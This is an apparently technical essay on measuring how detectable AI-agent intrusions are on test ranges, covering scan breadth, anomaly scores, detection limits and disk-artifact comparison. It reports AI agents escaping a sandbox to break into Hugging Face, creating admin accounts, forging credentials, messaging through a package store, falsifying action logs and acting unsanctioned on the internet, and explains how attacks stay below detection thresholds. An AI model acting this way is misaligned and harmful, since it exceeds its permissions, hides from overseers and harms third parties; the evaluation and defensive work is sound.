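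Balassone and colleagues report that agents with different assigned identities began with the same kinds of scan. On the harder range, agents that had run out of options kept repeating scans. The count of about 40 hosts mapped through the proxy is closer to a measurement, but that range had only about 15 hosts. The count may include supporting infrastructure or several addresses for one machine.

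*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) was better suited to comparing breadth, because ten professionals and several AI agents tested the same university network of about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets. The professionals all began by scanning, and the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, followed a similar workflow, but these descriptions of method don't show how many addresses each tried. One professional also did a lot of outside reconnaissance before receiving the machine that recorded the work, so even a perfect count from that machine would have been too low.

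A scan command in the logs gives only an upper limit on how widely the attacker scanned. The evaluator needs the command's output or flow records to find the actual breadth. For example, one command in the published agent logs for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* uses the scanning program Nmap to scan every port on a block of 256 addresses, with a few exclusions. Scanning all of the roughly 250 remaining addresses would cover about 16 million host-port pairs (250 × 65,535). But Nmap normally checks which addresses respond and scans ports only on those. If ten hosts respond, the port scan covers about 655,000 pairs.

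Honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract attackers, provide real measurements, but not of known AI agents. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoys that imitated exposed servers for running language models. Of the source addresses that contacted them, 65.38% reached only one decoy and 8.27% reached all four. These figures don't show that most of the attackers scanned narrowly, because even a source that had scanned millions of other addresses could reach at most four decoys. The researchers also consider it possible that one attacker used many source addresses.

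## Anomaly scores against normal traffic

Six failed logins in an hour could easily be typing mistakes in a large office, but on a small network at night they may be the only ones all week. An anomaly score distinguishes the two cases by measuring how far the telemetry departs from normal activity on that network, so the evaluator needs a model of that activity as well as a record of the attack.

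### From telemetry to a percentile

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the features and the length of the time window. A feature is a number calculated from the telemetry in one window, such as the count of failed logins, process starts or new destinations.
2. Fit a scorer to some of the windows from the control runs.
3. Apply the scorer to the remaining control windows and to the attack windows.
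4. Report where each attack score falls among the scores of the held-out control windows.

The windows in the last step have to be held out because a scorer tends to give low scores to its own training data. Comparing the attack with the training windows would make it look more unusual than it was.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) sets out the formal version of this comparison. With *n* held-out windows, each attack window gets a p-value:

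*p* = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as the attack score) / (*n* + 1).

If one of 99 held-out windows scores at least as high as the attack window, *p* is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 2/100, which puts the attack window at the 98th percentile. The 1 added to the numerator prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite amount of normal data could justify. The p-value is valid if a new attacker-free window would be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Running the control at night and the attack during simulated office hours would break this assumption.

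The method doesn't depend on how the scorer works. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) treats the method as a wrapper around any model trained on clean data, including a black box. Percentiles therefore put very different scorers on the same scale.

With *n* held-out windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), as *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) points out. An evaluator who holds out five of ten six-hour control runs has 30 one-hour windows, which give a minimum p-value of 3.2%, or 360 five-minute windows, which give a minimum of 0.28%. But neighbouring five-minute windows often resemble each other, so 360 of them contain less information than 360 independent observations. Holding out whole runs is better than picking windows at random, which would leave close neighbours of the held-out windows in the training data.

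Run A has 72 five-minute windows. Even without an attacker, about 0.7 of them would fall above the 99th percentile on average. If the windows were independent, just over half of attacker-free runs would have at least one. The most extreme window is therefore a poor summary of a run. The number of windows above the 99th percentile is more useful, provided the report also gives the 0.7 expected by chance.

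Percentiles also don't show how far the attack went beyond the normal range. If no held-out window has more than 15 failed logins, attack windows with 20 and 2,000 failures both get the minimum p-value, so the report should include the raw scores too.

### A limit on every detector

A poor score from one detector doesn't show that an attack was quiet, because a better detector might have caught it. However, one limit applies to every detector using the same telemetry.

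Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the probability distribution of the telemetry without the attack and *P*<sub>1</sub> the distribution with it. Any detector with a fixed rule raises an alarm for some set of possible telemetry and stays silent for the rest. Its true-positive rate is the probability of that set under *P*<sub>1</sub>, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under *P*<sub>0</sub>. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set, so

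true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(*P*<sub>0</sub>, *P*<sub>1</sub>).

If TV is 0.3, a detector that catches 80% of attacks must raise false alarms in at least 50% of normal cases. The best possible detector reaches this limit exactly. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses the equivalent fact that the best test's false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities add up to 1 − TV. The paper is about covert radio, where a warden tries to tell a faint transmission from static. An evaluator faces the same statistical problem in telling an attacker's events from ordinary ones.

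Total variation is awkward to calculate over many time windows. Bash and colleagues therefore turn to Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which researchers in steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking data) also use. For telemetry with and without an attack, it is

*D*(*P*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>0</sub>) = Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) ln[*P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)/*P*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)],

where the sum runs over every possible observation *x*. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the one in the threshold random walk. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio when the attack is present. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

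Likelihood ratios from independent windows multiply, so their logarithms add. If each hour contributes 1.5 nats and the hours are independent, six hours contribute 9. Pinsker's inequality then connects the total to the limit on detectors:

TV ≤ √(*D*/2).

A divergence of 0.02 nats gives a limit of 0.1, so no detector's true-positive rate could exceed its false-positive rate by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which is uninformative because the two rates can never differ by more than that. Since Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit, it can show that an attack was hard to detect but not that it was easy.

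### Six failed logins on two networks

The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the normal rate is *a* per hour and the rate during the attack is *b*, the divergence for one hour is

*D* = *b* ln(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*).

An attacker who causes an average of six failed logins an hour raises the rate from 10 to 16 on a busy network, and from 1 to 7 on a quiet one. The divergences are

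16 ln(16/10) − 6 = 1.52 nats and 7 ln(7/1) − 6 = 7.62 nats.

| One hour of telemetry | Busy network | Quiet network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal failed logins | 10 | 1 |
| Failed logins with the attacker | 16 | 7 |
| KL divergence | 1.52 nats | 7.62 nats |
| Best alarm threshold | 13 or more | 4 or more |
| True-positive rate | 81% | 92% |
| False-positive rate | 21% | 2% |
| Total variation distance | 0.60 | 0.90 |

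The best detector catches more attacked hours on the quiet network than on the busy one, with about a tenth of the false alarms. A typical attacked hour multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2,000 on the quiet network and by about 4.6 (e<sup>1.52</sup>) on the busy one.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so a report should state which order it uses. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) uses *D*(*P*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>1</sub>), which gives 1.30 nats for the busy network and 4.05 for the quiet one. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on the total variation distance in either order, and the evaluator can use the lower of the two. For the busy network the bounds are 0.87 and 0.81, both well above the true distance of 0.60. For the quiet network both bounds are useless because they exceed 1, the largest value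 the distance can take. The evaluator then has to compute the distance directly from the Poisson probabilities.

The defender can detect an intrusion more easily by observing it for longer. Over six hours, the busy network's divergence adds up to 9.12 nats, and the best detector's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by about 96 percentage points. A one-hour score would leave out much of this evidence, so it helps to score the whole run as well as its separate windows.

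Soltani and colleagues found that a sender who inserts extra packets into someone else's traffic can hide a number that grows with the square root of the number of normal packets. An evaluator should therefore compare an excess with the square root of the normal count rather than the count itself. Six extra events are 1.9 times the square root of a normal count of 10 but only 0.95 times the square root of a normal count of 40, so four times as much normal activity makes the same excess half as prominent.

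### When the Poisson model fails

Soltani and colleagues also note that packet arrivals on many networks do not follow a Poisson process. The records on the invented 20-host range don't either. A Poisson count with a mean of 248,000 would have a standard deviation of about 500 (√248,000), but the control runs have a standard deviation of 9,000, 18 times as large.

This makes an enormous difference to the result. Run A's total of 260,000 records would give a divergence of about 286 nats under the Poisson model, which would make the attack impossible to miss. A normal distribution with the observed standard deviation gives

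12,000² / (2 × 9,000²) = 0.89 nats.

The second figure agrees with the earlier subtraction, which could not show that the attacker caused any records. Before using the Poisson formula, the evaluator should check that the variance of the control counts is close to their mean.

The hourly windows may not be independent. If a service retries an old password every minute, a high count of failed logins in one hour makes a high count in the next more likely. Adding up the hourly divergences would then count some of the same evidence twice.

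The limit also applies only to the features in the calculation. If all six of the attacker's logins use account names that don't exist, a detector that checks names could easily beat one that uses only the hourly count. A low divergence for one feature shows only that the feature was uninformative, and the attack may still be detectable from others. The distribution of the full telemetry would give a limit for every detector, but nobody knows that distribution for a real network, so evaluators must use practical scores.

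### Four practical scores

Per-feature surprise gives a high score to a value that is rare in the baseline. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes two versions. One is 1/*p*, where *p* is the value's estimated probability. The other is *tn*/*r*, where *t* is the time since the last new value, *n* is the number of training observations and *r* is the number of different values among them. If the training sequence is AABBB and the next value is C, the first score is 6 and the second is 3 × 5/2 = 7.5. The second score is highest for a feature that has taken few values and hasn't produced a new one for a long time.

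Surprise is easy to explain because each feature has its own score. But adding the scores assumes that the features are independent. A single network sweep raises the number of connections, new destinations and unanswered contacts, so a total would count it three times.

Mahalanobis distance takes these relationships into account. For a window with features *x*, it is

*d* = √[(*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *μ*)],

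where *μ* contains the normal averages and Σ, here a matrix rather than a sum, describes how the features vary together. Suppose logins and file accesses normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A window where both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If logins are two standard deviations above average and file accesses two below, the distance is 6.3, even though each feature is no further from its own average than before.

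This assumes that normal windows form a single, roughly oval cloud. But office hours and nights may form two separate clouds, with the average in the empty space between them. A window in that space would get a low score despite being unlike anything in the baseline. The evaluator can fit separate models for day and night, but each will have less data.

An isolation forest doesn't assume that normal traffic follows a particular distribution. It builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly picks a feature and splits the windows at a random value. Unusual windows tend to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short average path means a high score. The method works well when anomalies are few and lie apart from the other windows. It is better for finding unusual windows than for measuring how extreme they are, because its splits fall within the range of the training data. A window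 with a thousand failed logins may score no higher than one just above the normal maximum.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested a combination of isolation forests and z-scores, which give each feature's distance from its average in standard deviations. On windows of synthetic flow records, the combination had an AUROC of 0.87, meaning a random anomalous window would outscore a random normal one 87% of the time. It also wrongly flagged harmless periodic traffic. A language model with notes about normal activity reached 0.93, and in one case it correctly attributed high traffic to a regular activity, such as a backup. Adding the time of day as a feature might have given the simpler method some of the same information.

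An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each window into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score. An autoencoder can capture complicated patterns, but the score works only if the network reconstructs normal windows well and attacks badly. It may reconstruct both well if it has too much capacity, or neither if it has too little training data. Five control runs provide only 360 five-minute windows for training, so the simpler scores are probably more reliable on a small range.

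### Is an anomaly score just an alert without a threshold?

An anomaly score is largely a detector itself. Many products raise alerts when an anomaly score passes a threshold, and reporting the score removes only the threshold. The score still depends on the choice of features and model, which can affect the result as much as a rule set does.

Suppose four scorers produce these counts of windows above the 99th percentile:

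| Scorer | Run A | Run B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Surprise, failed logins | 31 | 5 |
| Surprise, ports tried per host | 6 | 14 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all features | 24 | 17 |
| Isolation forest, all features | 9 | 12 |

Run A looks louder on two of the scorers and run B on the other two. All eight counts are well above the 0.7 expected by chance, so both runs clearly disturbed the network. But an evaluator who reported only one scorer could have ranked either run as louder. Reporting several scorers avoids this, as long as the evaluator chooses them before seeing the attack data. Averaging the four would hide the disagreement, which is informative here because it comes partly from run A's password guessing and run B's deep port scans.

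Anomaly scores have one advantage over detection rules: they don't require anyone to have seen the attack before. They are less useful for deciding whether something is malicious. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the security company Sophos, describes research that combined anomaly detection with language models to improve a classifier of command lines. The benefit came from finding varied harmless commands to train on, not from finding malicious ones.

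A high percentile can also overstate the chance that a defender would have caught the attack, because an anomaly score measures only how much the attack stood out. In two weeks of customer telemetry, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 high and critical alerts, or about one per 145 million events. Flagging the most unusual 0.01% of those events would have produced over a billion flags. The quiet network in the login example has the same problem. If an attacker is active in one hour out of 10,000, the best detector's 2% false-positive rate means about 190 false alarms for each attacked hour.

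### What happens without simulated users

If a range has no simulated users, its baseline contains few innocent mistakes, and almost anything an attacker does will look unusual.

Under the Poisson formula, six extra failed logins give a divergence of 19 nats when the normal rate is 0.1 failures an hour, compared with 1.52 on the busy network. The divergence grows without limit as the normal rate approaches zero. At zero, a single failure would prove that an attacker was present, so every attacker who mistyped a password would get the same infinite score.

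If the control runs contain no failures in 60 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.05 an hour, at 95% confidence, so an evaluator shouldn't assume it is zero. With that upper limit, six extra failures give at least 23 nats. This is still a very high score, but it reflects how empty the range is more than what the attacker did.

Simulated activity can also be too regular. Mahoney and Chan demonstrated this with a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examined one byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if the byte had a value that never appeared in training. They ran it on a simulated network from 1999 that DARPA had funded for testing intrusion detectors. Using only the third byte of the source address, the detector found 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, which was competitive with the best systems in the original evaluation.

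The result was an artifact of the simulation. The simulation's attacker-free traffic contained only 29 outside client addresses, so a new address looked suspicious. Traffic from a real university server contained 24,924, and 53% of those first appeared in the second half of the data. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the real traffic into the simulated traffic, the same detector found none of the 177 attacks.

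Another clue was a packet field called time to live, which drops by one at each router. Its value was one lower in hostile packets than in background traffic, probably because different physical machines generated the two. Modern ranges can have the same flaw if the simulated users run on one kind of machine and the attacker on another. The evaluator should remove features that only identify the attacker's machine before fitting a scorer.

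More recent ranges try to make normal activity less predictable. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) uses scripted users who browse the web and open files on a server at partly random times. Its scripted attackers use the same software components as these users, which should reduce differences between attack and normal traffic caused only by how the range generates traffic. An AI agent brings its own tools, so this reduction would not apply to its traffic.

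The baseline includes more than user activity. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) divides normal data into human activity, industrial equipment operation and background activity. Its simulated people have five roles, including office staff, engineers and potential phishing victims, and they email each other. A test range with realistic staff but no backups or software updates would make some attacks look more unusual than they would on a real network.

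Simulated users with random timing can still look automated. In *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to distinguish computers that people use from printers, servers and other automated devices on a university network. The models were over 90% accurate. The researchers then applied them to simulated users from MITRE, the organisation that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, running with default settings on 14 virtual machines. Each model's average score for these users was between 0.24 and 0.31, on a scale from 0 (non-human) to 1 (human).

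Adding a one-hour break after a random number of tasks raised the scores. The test may have been somewhat unfair to the software, because Lamp and colleagues ran it on Linux servers without its Windows activities, and the training data labelled servers as non-human. The low scores could partly reflect the machines rather than the behaviour. Even so, the study gives evaluators a practical way to check simulated users against real ones before using the simulation as a baseline.

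### Attacks in the training data

A baseline from a real network avoids these artefacts, but it may contain attacks. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in their university traffic, including probes for a backdoor left by a worm. A scorer trained on such data may learn that probes are normal.

Attacks among the held-out windows cause a different error. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that they tend to make p-values too large, because they usually have high scores too. In the example with 360 held-out windows, suppose 5%, or 18, contain an earlier attack and score higher than the new one, while all the others score lower. The new attack's p-value is then 19/361, or 5.3%, instead of 0.28%, so the same attack falls from above the 99th percentile to below the 95th.

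Evaluators should remove a window from the baseline only if they can identify an attack in it, and they should report how many windows they removed. Some strange windows show rare but legitimate activity. Deleting those would make normal traffic look more uniform than it is, so the attacker would look noisier.

### Coding agents in the baseline

Ordinary office activity now includes AI coding agents, which write and run software for employees, and their work can look a lot like an intrusion. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses the detection rules that AI agents triggered on Windows computers over seven days in June 2026. Among rules that block an action, credential access accounted for 56.2% of the hits and running suspicious programs or commands for 28.8%, counted by the number of machines affected. Among rules that only record activity, evasion accounted for 38.5% and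 command and control, which is an attacker's communication with compromised machines, for 34.0%.

Many of the credential hits came from agents automating a web browser, which involved decrypting the browser's stored data. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. Codex tried several times with one Windows tool, and when Sophos' software blocked those attempts, it switched to another tool, which was also blocked. An attacker might well do the same, and a measure of failed attempts would count both Codex's and the attacker's.

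Sophos describes the data as a first-pass sample. It doesn't say how many computers ran agents without triggering a rule, so we can't use the percentages to calculate what share of computers running agents triggered one. The percentages are also based on rule hits rather than raw telemetry.

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers about 16.9 million customer alerts from Intezer, which sells automated alert triage and has a commercial interest in showing that it is needed. Of these alerts, 0.43% were related to AI. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as legitimate activity, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02% as real attacks. The real attacks were phishing emails that used AI companies' names, not intrusions by the customers' own agents.

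These figures depend on Intezer's customers and its classifications. One detection at one customer, caused by a coding agent setting up a command-line environment, accounted for 55% of the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. The growth figures are less clear, because Fishbein reports the same 685% increase between February and June for both the number of AI-related alerts and their share of all alerts, and elsewhere describes an 18-fold rise in six months.

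Benign agents can also set off anomaly detectors that use raw telemetry. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. STIDE flagged 26 of 28 clean runs by AI agents, apparently because harmless work produced unfamiliar sequences. A high score from such a detector may show only that an AI agent is present.

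In the Poisson example, suppose coding agents on the quiet network cause six failed logins an hour as they try different ways to complete their tasks. The normal rate rises from 1 to 7, and the rate during the attack rises from 7 to 13. The same six failures by the attacker now give 13 ln(13/7) − 6 = 2.05 nats, down from 7.62.

An evaluator can test for this with extra control runs in which the same model and harness do ordinary programming work on the range. If these runs score as high as the attack, the scorer is probably detecting the agent rather than the intrusion. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test a detector of AI agents. Its "behavioural twins" run the same scripts as the agents but contact ordinary web services instead of a language model, so their processes, connections and timing match the agents'.

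An AI coding agent was operating the test equipment in that study, and in the first run the detector attributed a program from the experiment to the agent, which had indeed started it. Evaluators who use a coding agent to help run a range could easily repeat this problem, so they should keep the agent's activity off the monitored machines. Otherwise, it will become part of both the baseline and the attack data.

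The results should include scores against two baselines, one with only simulated people and one that also has coding agents. They should also include the number of agents and their tasks, because one agent fixing a web page produces a very different baseline from twenty agents installing software.

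## Files and other artifacts left on disk

A script that an attacker copied to a server may still be there months after the scanning has stopped. Investigators often see a disk only after the attack has ended, so leftover files can be the best evidence they get.

| What persists | Example | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and scripts | A password-testing program copied to a server | The attacker's processes |
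| Temporary output | A text file of scan results | The attacker's processes |
| Accounts and keys | A new administrator account | The attacker's processes |
| Scheduled tasks | A script that runs every ten minutes | The attacker's processes |
| Changed configuration | A folder that the antivirus software no longer checks | The attacker's processes |
| Shell history | A list of the commands typed in a session | The shell, automatically |
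| Log entries | A line saying that the new account logged in | The operating system |

Shell history and log entries are records of what the attacker did, while everything else in the table is an artifact the attacker made. If an attacker creates an account, the account counts as an artifact and the log entry about it counts as an event. Counting the log entry as an artifact too would count the same act twice.

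The evaluator should group changed paths into artifacts before counting, because one artifact can involve several files. For example, creating an account on a Linux machine might change four system files and add a home folder with three start-up files in it, and those eight changed paths should count as one new account.

### Comparing two snapshots

Garfinkel, Nelson and Young (2012), in *A general strategy for differential forensic analysis*, describe how to compare a baseline copy of a disk with a final copy and list the operations that turn one into the other. On a range, the procedure has five steps:

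1. Reset the range, let the start-up activity settle and copy every disk.
2. Run the attack, then copy every disk again.
3. List the items that the second copy shows as created, changed, deleted or renamed.
4. Make the same list for a control run of the same length, and remove the paths that appear in both.
5. Trace each remaining path to the process that changed it.

The copies should be read-only so that someone else can repeat the count. For example, *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI incident responders, supplies frozen disk snapshots from ten ranges, with the logs, configuration changes and leftover files still in place.

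In step 3, a comparison that looks only at paths reports a renamed file as one deletion and one creation, so an attacker who renames a folder of 40 files would seem to have deleted 40 files and created 40. Garfinkel and colleagues' program avoids this by also using the number the file system gives each file, which stays the same when the name changes.

Dates are a poor way to find new files. A file that arrived during the attack can have an older date because the copying program preserved it, or because someone tampered with the date or the clock. The evaluator should identify new files by comparing copies of the disk from before and after the attack, and treat an impossible date as a reason to look more closely.

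Step 4 removes a lot, because computers constantly change their own files. Garfinkel and colleagues measured this on an employee's computer in a simulated company. Over three days it gained 1,157 files, lost 98, renamed 566 and changed the contents of 981. Another 4,275 had changed properties, such as dates. Software updates and Windows background activity dominated these changes, although the employee was also using the computer.

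Removing whole paths can also remove the attacker's changes. Windows keeps many of its settings in a few database files called registry hives, which change during any run. If the attacker adds a start-up program to a hive, step 4 discards that change along with the background ones. Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a second program that compares the entries inside a hive. An evaluator can likewise compare account lists, key files and scheduled scripts line by line, even when the control run changes them too.

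A snapshot doesn't show which process made a change, so step 5 depends on a sensor that records file activity. With that sensor, the process tracing used to label events also works for files.

### The 88 changes left over

In run A, 3,100 paths change between the two snapshots. Of these, 2,950 also change in the control run, which leaves 150. The evaluator traces 62 of the 150 to an attacker process and can't trace the other 88.

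The 62 traced paths might break down like this:

| Type | Paths | Items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tools and scripts | 20 | 20 |
| Temporary output | 22 | 22 |
| Accounts and keys | 9 | 2 |
| Scheduled tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Changed configuration | 4 | 4 |
| Shell history | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 51 |

Tracing picks up the four history files because the attacker's own shell wrote them, but they are records and don't count as items.

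Some of the 88 untraced paths are probably background activity. Many programs give temporary files random names, which never match between runs, and a weekly update may have happened during only one of the two runs. Other paths could come from the attacker acting through a system service, which process tracing can miss. Some may also be records of activity, such as the small file that a system process on desktop versions of Windows writes about a program when it first runs.

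Extra control runs help show how many leftover paths are normal. The evaluator can treat each one as if it were an attack, remove the paths that also change in the first control run, and count the rest. If nine extra runs leave 60 to 95 paths each, the attack run's 88 is within the normal range, and the attacker may not have caused any of them. If they leave 5 to 15 each, most of the 88 need another explanation.

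The 88 untraced paths are also few enough to read by hand. The report should give the 62 traced and 88 untraced paths as separate figures, list the untraced ones by host and type, and include the range from the control runs. Adding the 88 to the attacker's total would count background activity as the attacker's, while dropping them would assume the attacker changed none of them. The attacker may also have changed some of the 2,950 paths, so 150 is not a firm upper limit.

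### Leaving little and deleting much

Suppose the attacker in run A creates or changes 56 items and removes five of them, while the attacker in run B creates 70 and removes 67.

| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items left at the end | 51 | 3 |
| Most items present at any time | 52 | 48 |
| Data left at the end | 12 MB | 900 MB |
| Hosts with items left | 7 | 2 |
| Items still present after a reboot | 40 | 3 |

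Run B leaves far fewer items but 75 times as much data, because one of its three items is a copy of a database. The number of bytes mostly reflects the largest file, so it is a better guide to stolen data than to how many things a defender could find. The number of hosts matters for clean-up because someone has to examine each one. A file in a shared folder should count only on the host that stores it.

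At one point run B had almost as many items on the disks as run A, which its low final count doesn't show. The peak count helps distinguish an attacker who deletes many items from one who leaves few to begin with. Deletion also leaves records. Run B's 67 removals add at least 67 file events to its event count, and the file system may keep an entry for a deleted file until something overwrites it. Garfinkel and colleagues' file listings include such entries, but their comparison program ignores them.

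Two snapshots miss files created and deleted between them, so finding the peak requires records of file creation and deletion, or extra snapshots during the run. In Garfinkel and colleagues' data, comparing the first and last copies of the employee's disk over eight days gives 8,546 new files and 1,900 deleted ones. Splitting the same period into three comparisons gives totals of 9,070 and 2,112. Files created in one part and deleted in a later one probably explain some of the difference, although renames also affect the counts.

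A low final count may simply mean that the agent followed instructions to clean up. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two attack scenarios in a small Windows network, both ending with scored clean-up. In the simpler scenario, two checks require the agent to delete the folder containing its credential-stealing tool and turn the host's monitoring back on. An earlier step also requires an exclusion in the security settings, but neither check mentions removing it. An agent could therefore pass both checks and still leave the exclusion in place, which a snapshot comparison could catch.

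### What survives a reboot

Run A loses 11 items in a reboot because they were in a temporary folder that the system empties at start-up. Files that survive the reboot may stay inactive, so the evaluator should separately count the items that become active again.

In *CyberPersistBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly. They gave agents limited access to an already compromised machine and asked them to set up lasting access. The test software then withdrew the original credentials, restarted services or killed processes, and rebooted the machine or restarted or rebuilt its container, depending on the task. After each disruption, it looked for fresh evidence that the access still worked. It also checked that the operating system's own mechanisms had restored the access, so a background process that had kept running didn't count.

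In the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid script, configuration file or similar artifact in 74.9% of the 203 tasks. The system registered the artifact in 56.2% of tasks, the artifact worked in 48.3%, and it still worked after the final restart in 44.8%. So in about 40% of the tasks where the agent wrote a valid artifact, nothing it wrote passed every stage. Most of these failures happened before the first disruption, since artifacts that worked at all usually kept working.

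These figures count a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The agents also had instructions to make their access last, so the results don't show how many lasting artifacts an agent leaves when it has a different goal.

Counting new files would miss edits to existing ones, and one edited line may be enough to break a service. A defender could notice that failure much sooner than twenty new scripts in a temporary folder. Chen and colleagues checked whether the machine's legitimate functions still worked properly, and the functions did in only 64.0% to 80.7% of the agents' tasks, depending on the model and harness.

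### Counts from the Hugging Face intrusion

The fullest public evidence of what agents leave behind comes from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. In the first hours of 20 July, the company's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six pods (groups of containers) that the models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories in Artifactory, a software package store that the agents had been using to exchange messages.

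These counts cover only what was left at the end. Other pods and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted the previous afternoon, apparently by the agents themselves, since responders began stopping the runs only 26 minutes later. OpenAI had also rebuilt Artifactory in early July after finding an unauthorised account, repositories and plugins there, so the 22 accounts may leave out some that agents created in June. The report gives no peak count for any type of artifact.

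The number of artifacts depends heavily on the unit counted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found over 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board. OpenAI's 311 repositories cover much of the same kind of activity, though not exactly the same period or set of messages.

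Agents posted on this board by creating folders with the message in the folder's name. Each message adds an item but almost no bytes, so it would barely change a measure based on data volume. Comparing disk snapshots might not reveal the folders either, because an application can store them as rows in a database. The comparison would then show a single changed file.

A third count comes from an outside security company, HiddenLayer. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored their working material. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The page for its longer paper, *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, lists 547 objects, with the same 510 retrieved. The difference is trivial, but it shows that even a simple inventory needs a fixed date and a rule for what counts as an object.

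The 544 objects include tools, command output and stolen files, so the agents didn't write all of them. They also include a lot of duplication. For example, the agents built the same chain of steps for logging in to a cluster at least three times. Counting these as three artifacts rather than one function is right for measuring noise, because a defender could find any of the three. HiddenLayer saw only the uploads that went through two repositories during less than nine hours of a five-day campaign, so scaling the number up to the whole intrusion would be a guess.

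Copies of a file on several machines raise a similar problem. OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, and that one agent had prepared a control script for such workers to download. If all 41 had saved the script, there would be 41 files on disk but only one distinct file. Reporting both numbers distinguishes how widely an attack spread from how varied its tools were.

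The published accounts don't include a before-and-after disk comparison for the compromised machines. Elastic, a security software company, reports that Hugging Face's responders observed encryption keys and other artifacts left behind by the agents, but it doesn't say how many. The figures therefore show that agents can leave large numbers of artifacts, especially when many run at once, but they don't give a typical number per agent or per host.

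METR also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had successfully falsified some entries in their action logs, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. The falsification was small in scale, but it makes the log less reliable for identifying artifacts. A snapshot comparison is a useful check because it doesn't rely on the log.

### What a snapshot can't show

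To catch programs that run only in memory, the evaluator has to copy the memory while the machine is still running.

Changes to cloud services and identities may also not appear on any disk in the range. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found a signing key and code for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. The agents used the key and code to make new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. OpenAI notes that they therefore did not need to keep an implant on the target. A search for implants would have found nothing, even though the agents could return at will. Elastic recommends using audit logs from the cloud provider and from Kubernetes, which manages the containers, to catch this kind of activity.

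The same gap affects ranges with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent left accounts and other artifacts on GitHub, with instructions for reusing them. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were no longer independent. Restoring the range's disks would not have removed any of these leftovers. An agent that inherits working accounts may create fewer of its own and look tidier than the one before it. After every run, the evaluator should check outside services for leftovers as well as reset the machines.

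Many containers exist for only a few minutes and their disks are usually deleted with them, so a final snapshot would miss every file the attacker wrote there. Elastic notes that the agents' use of short-lived sandboxes also increased the number of different files and processes. Adding up the contents of every container could therefore inflate the count. The evaluator can save the changed files from each container before the system removes it, and report them separately from files on permanent disks.

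Finally, the harness writes files of its own, regardless of what the model does. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that stores credentials, uploaded files and a full transcript of each session on the machine where it runs. If that machine is part of the range, these files will appear in the comparison, and process tracing may label them as the attacker's because the harness started the attack.

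A control run with the harness installed and the model doing harmless work will reveal most of the files the harness leaves on disk. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) used a similar test on three programs for running language models. The researchers entered ten prompts containing unique keywords on each of six virtual machines, shut the machines down and searched the disk images for the conversations. An evaluator can put a unique keyword in the harmless task and search every disk for it, which finds harness files even if their names change from run to run.

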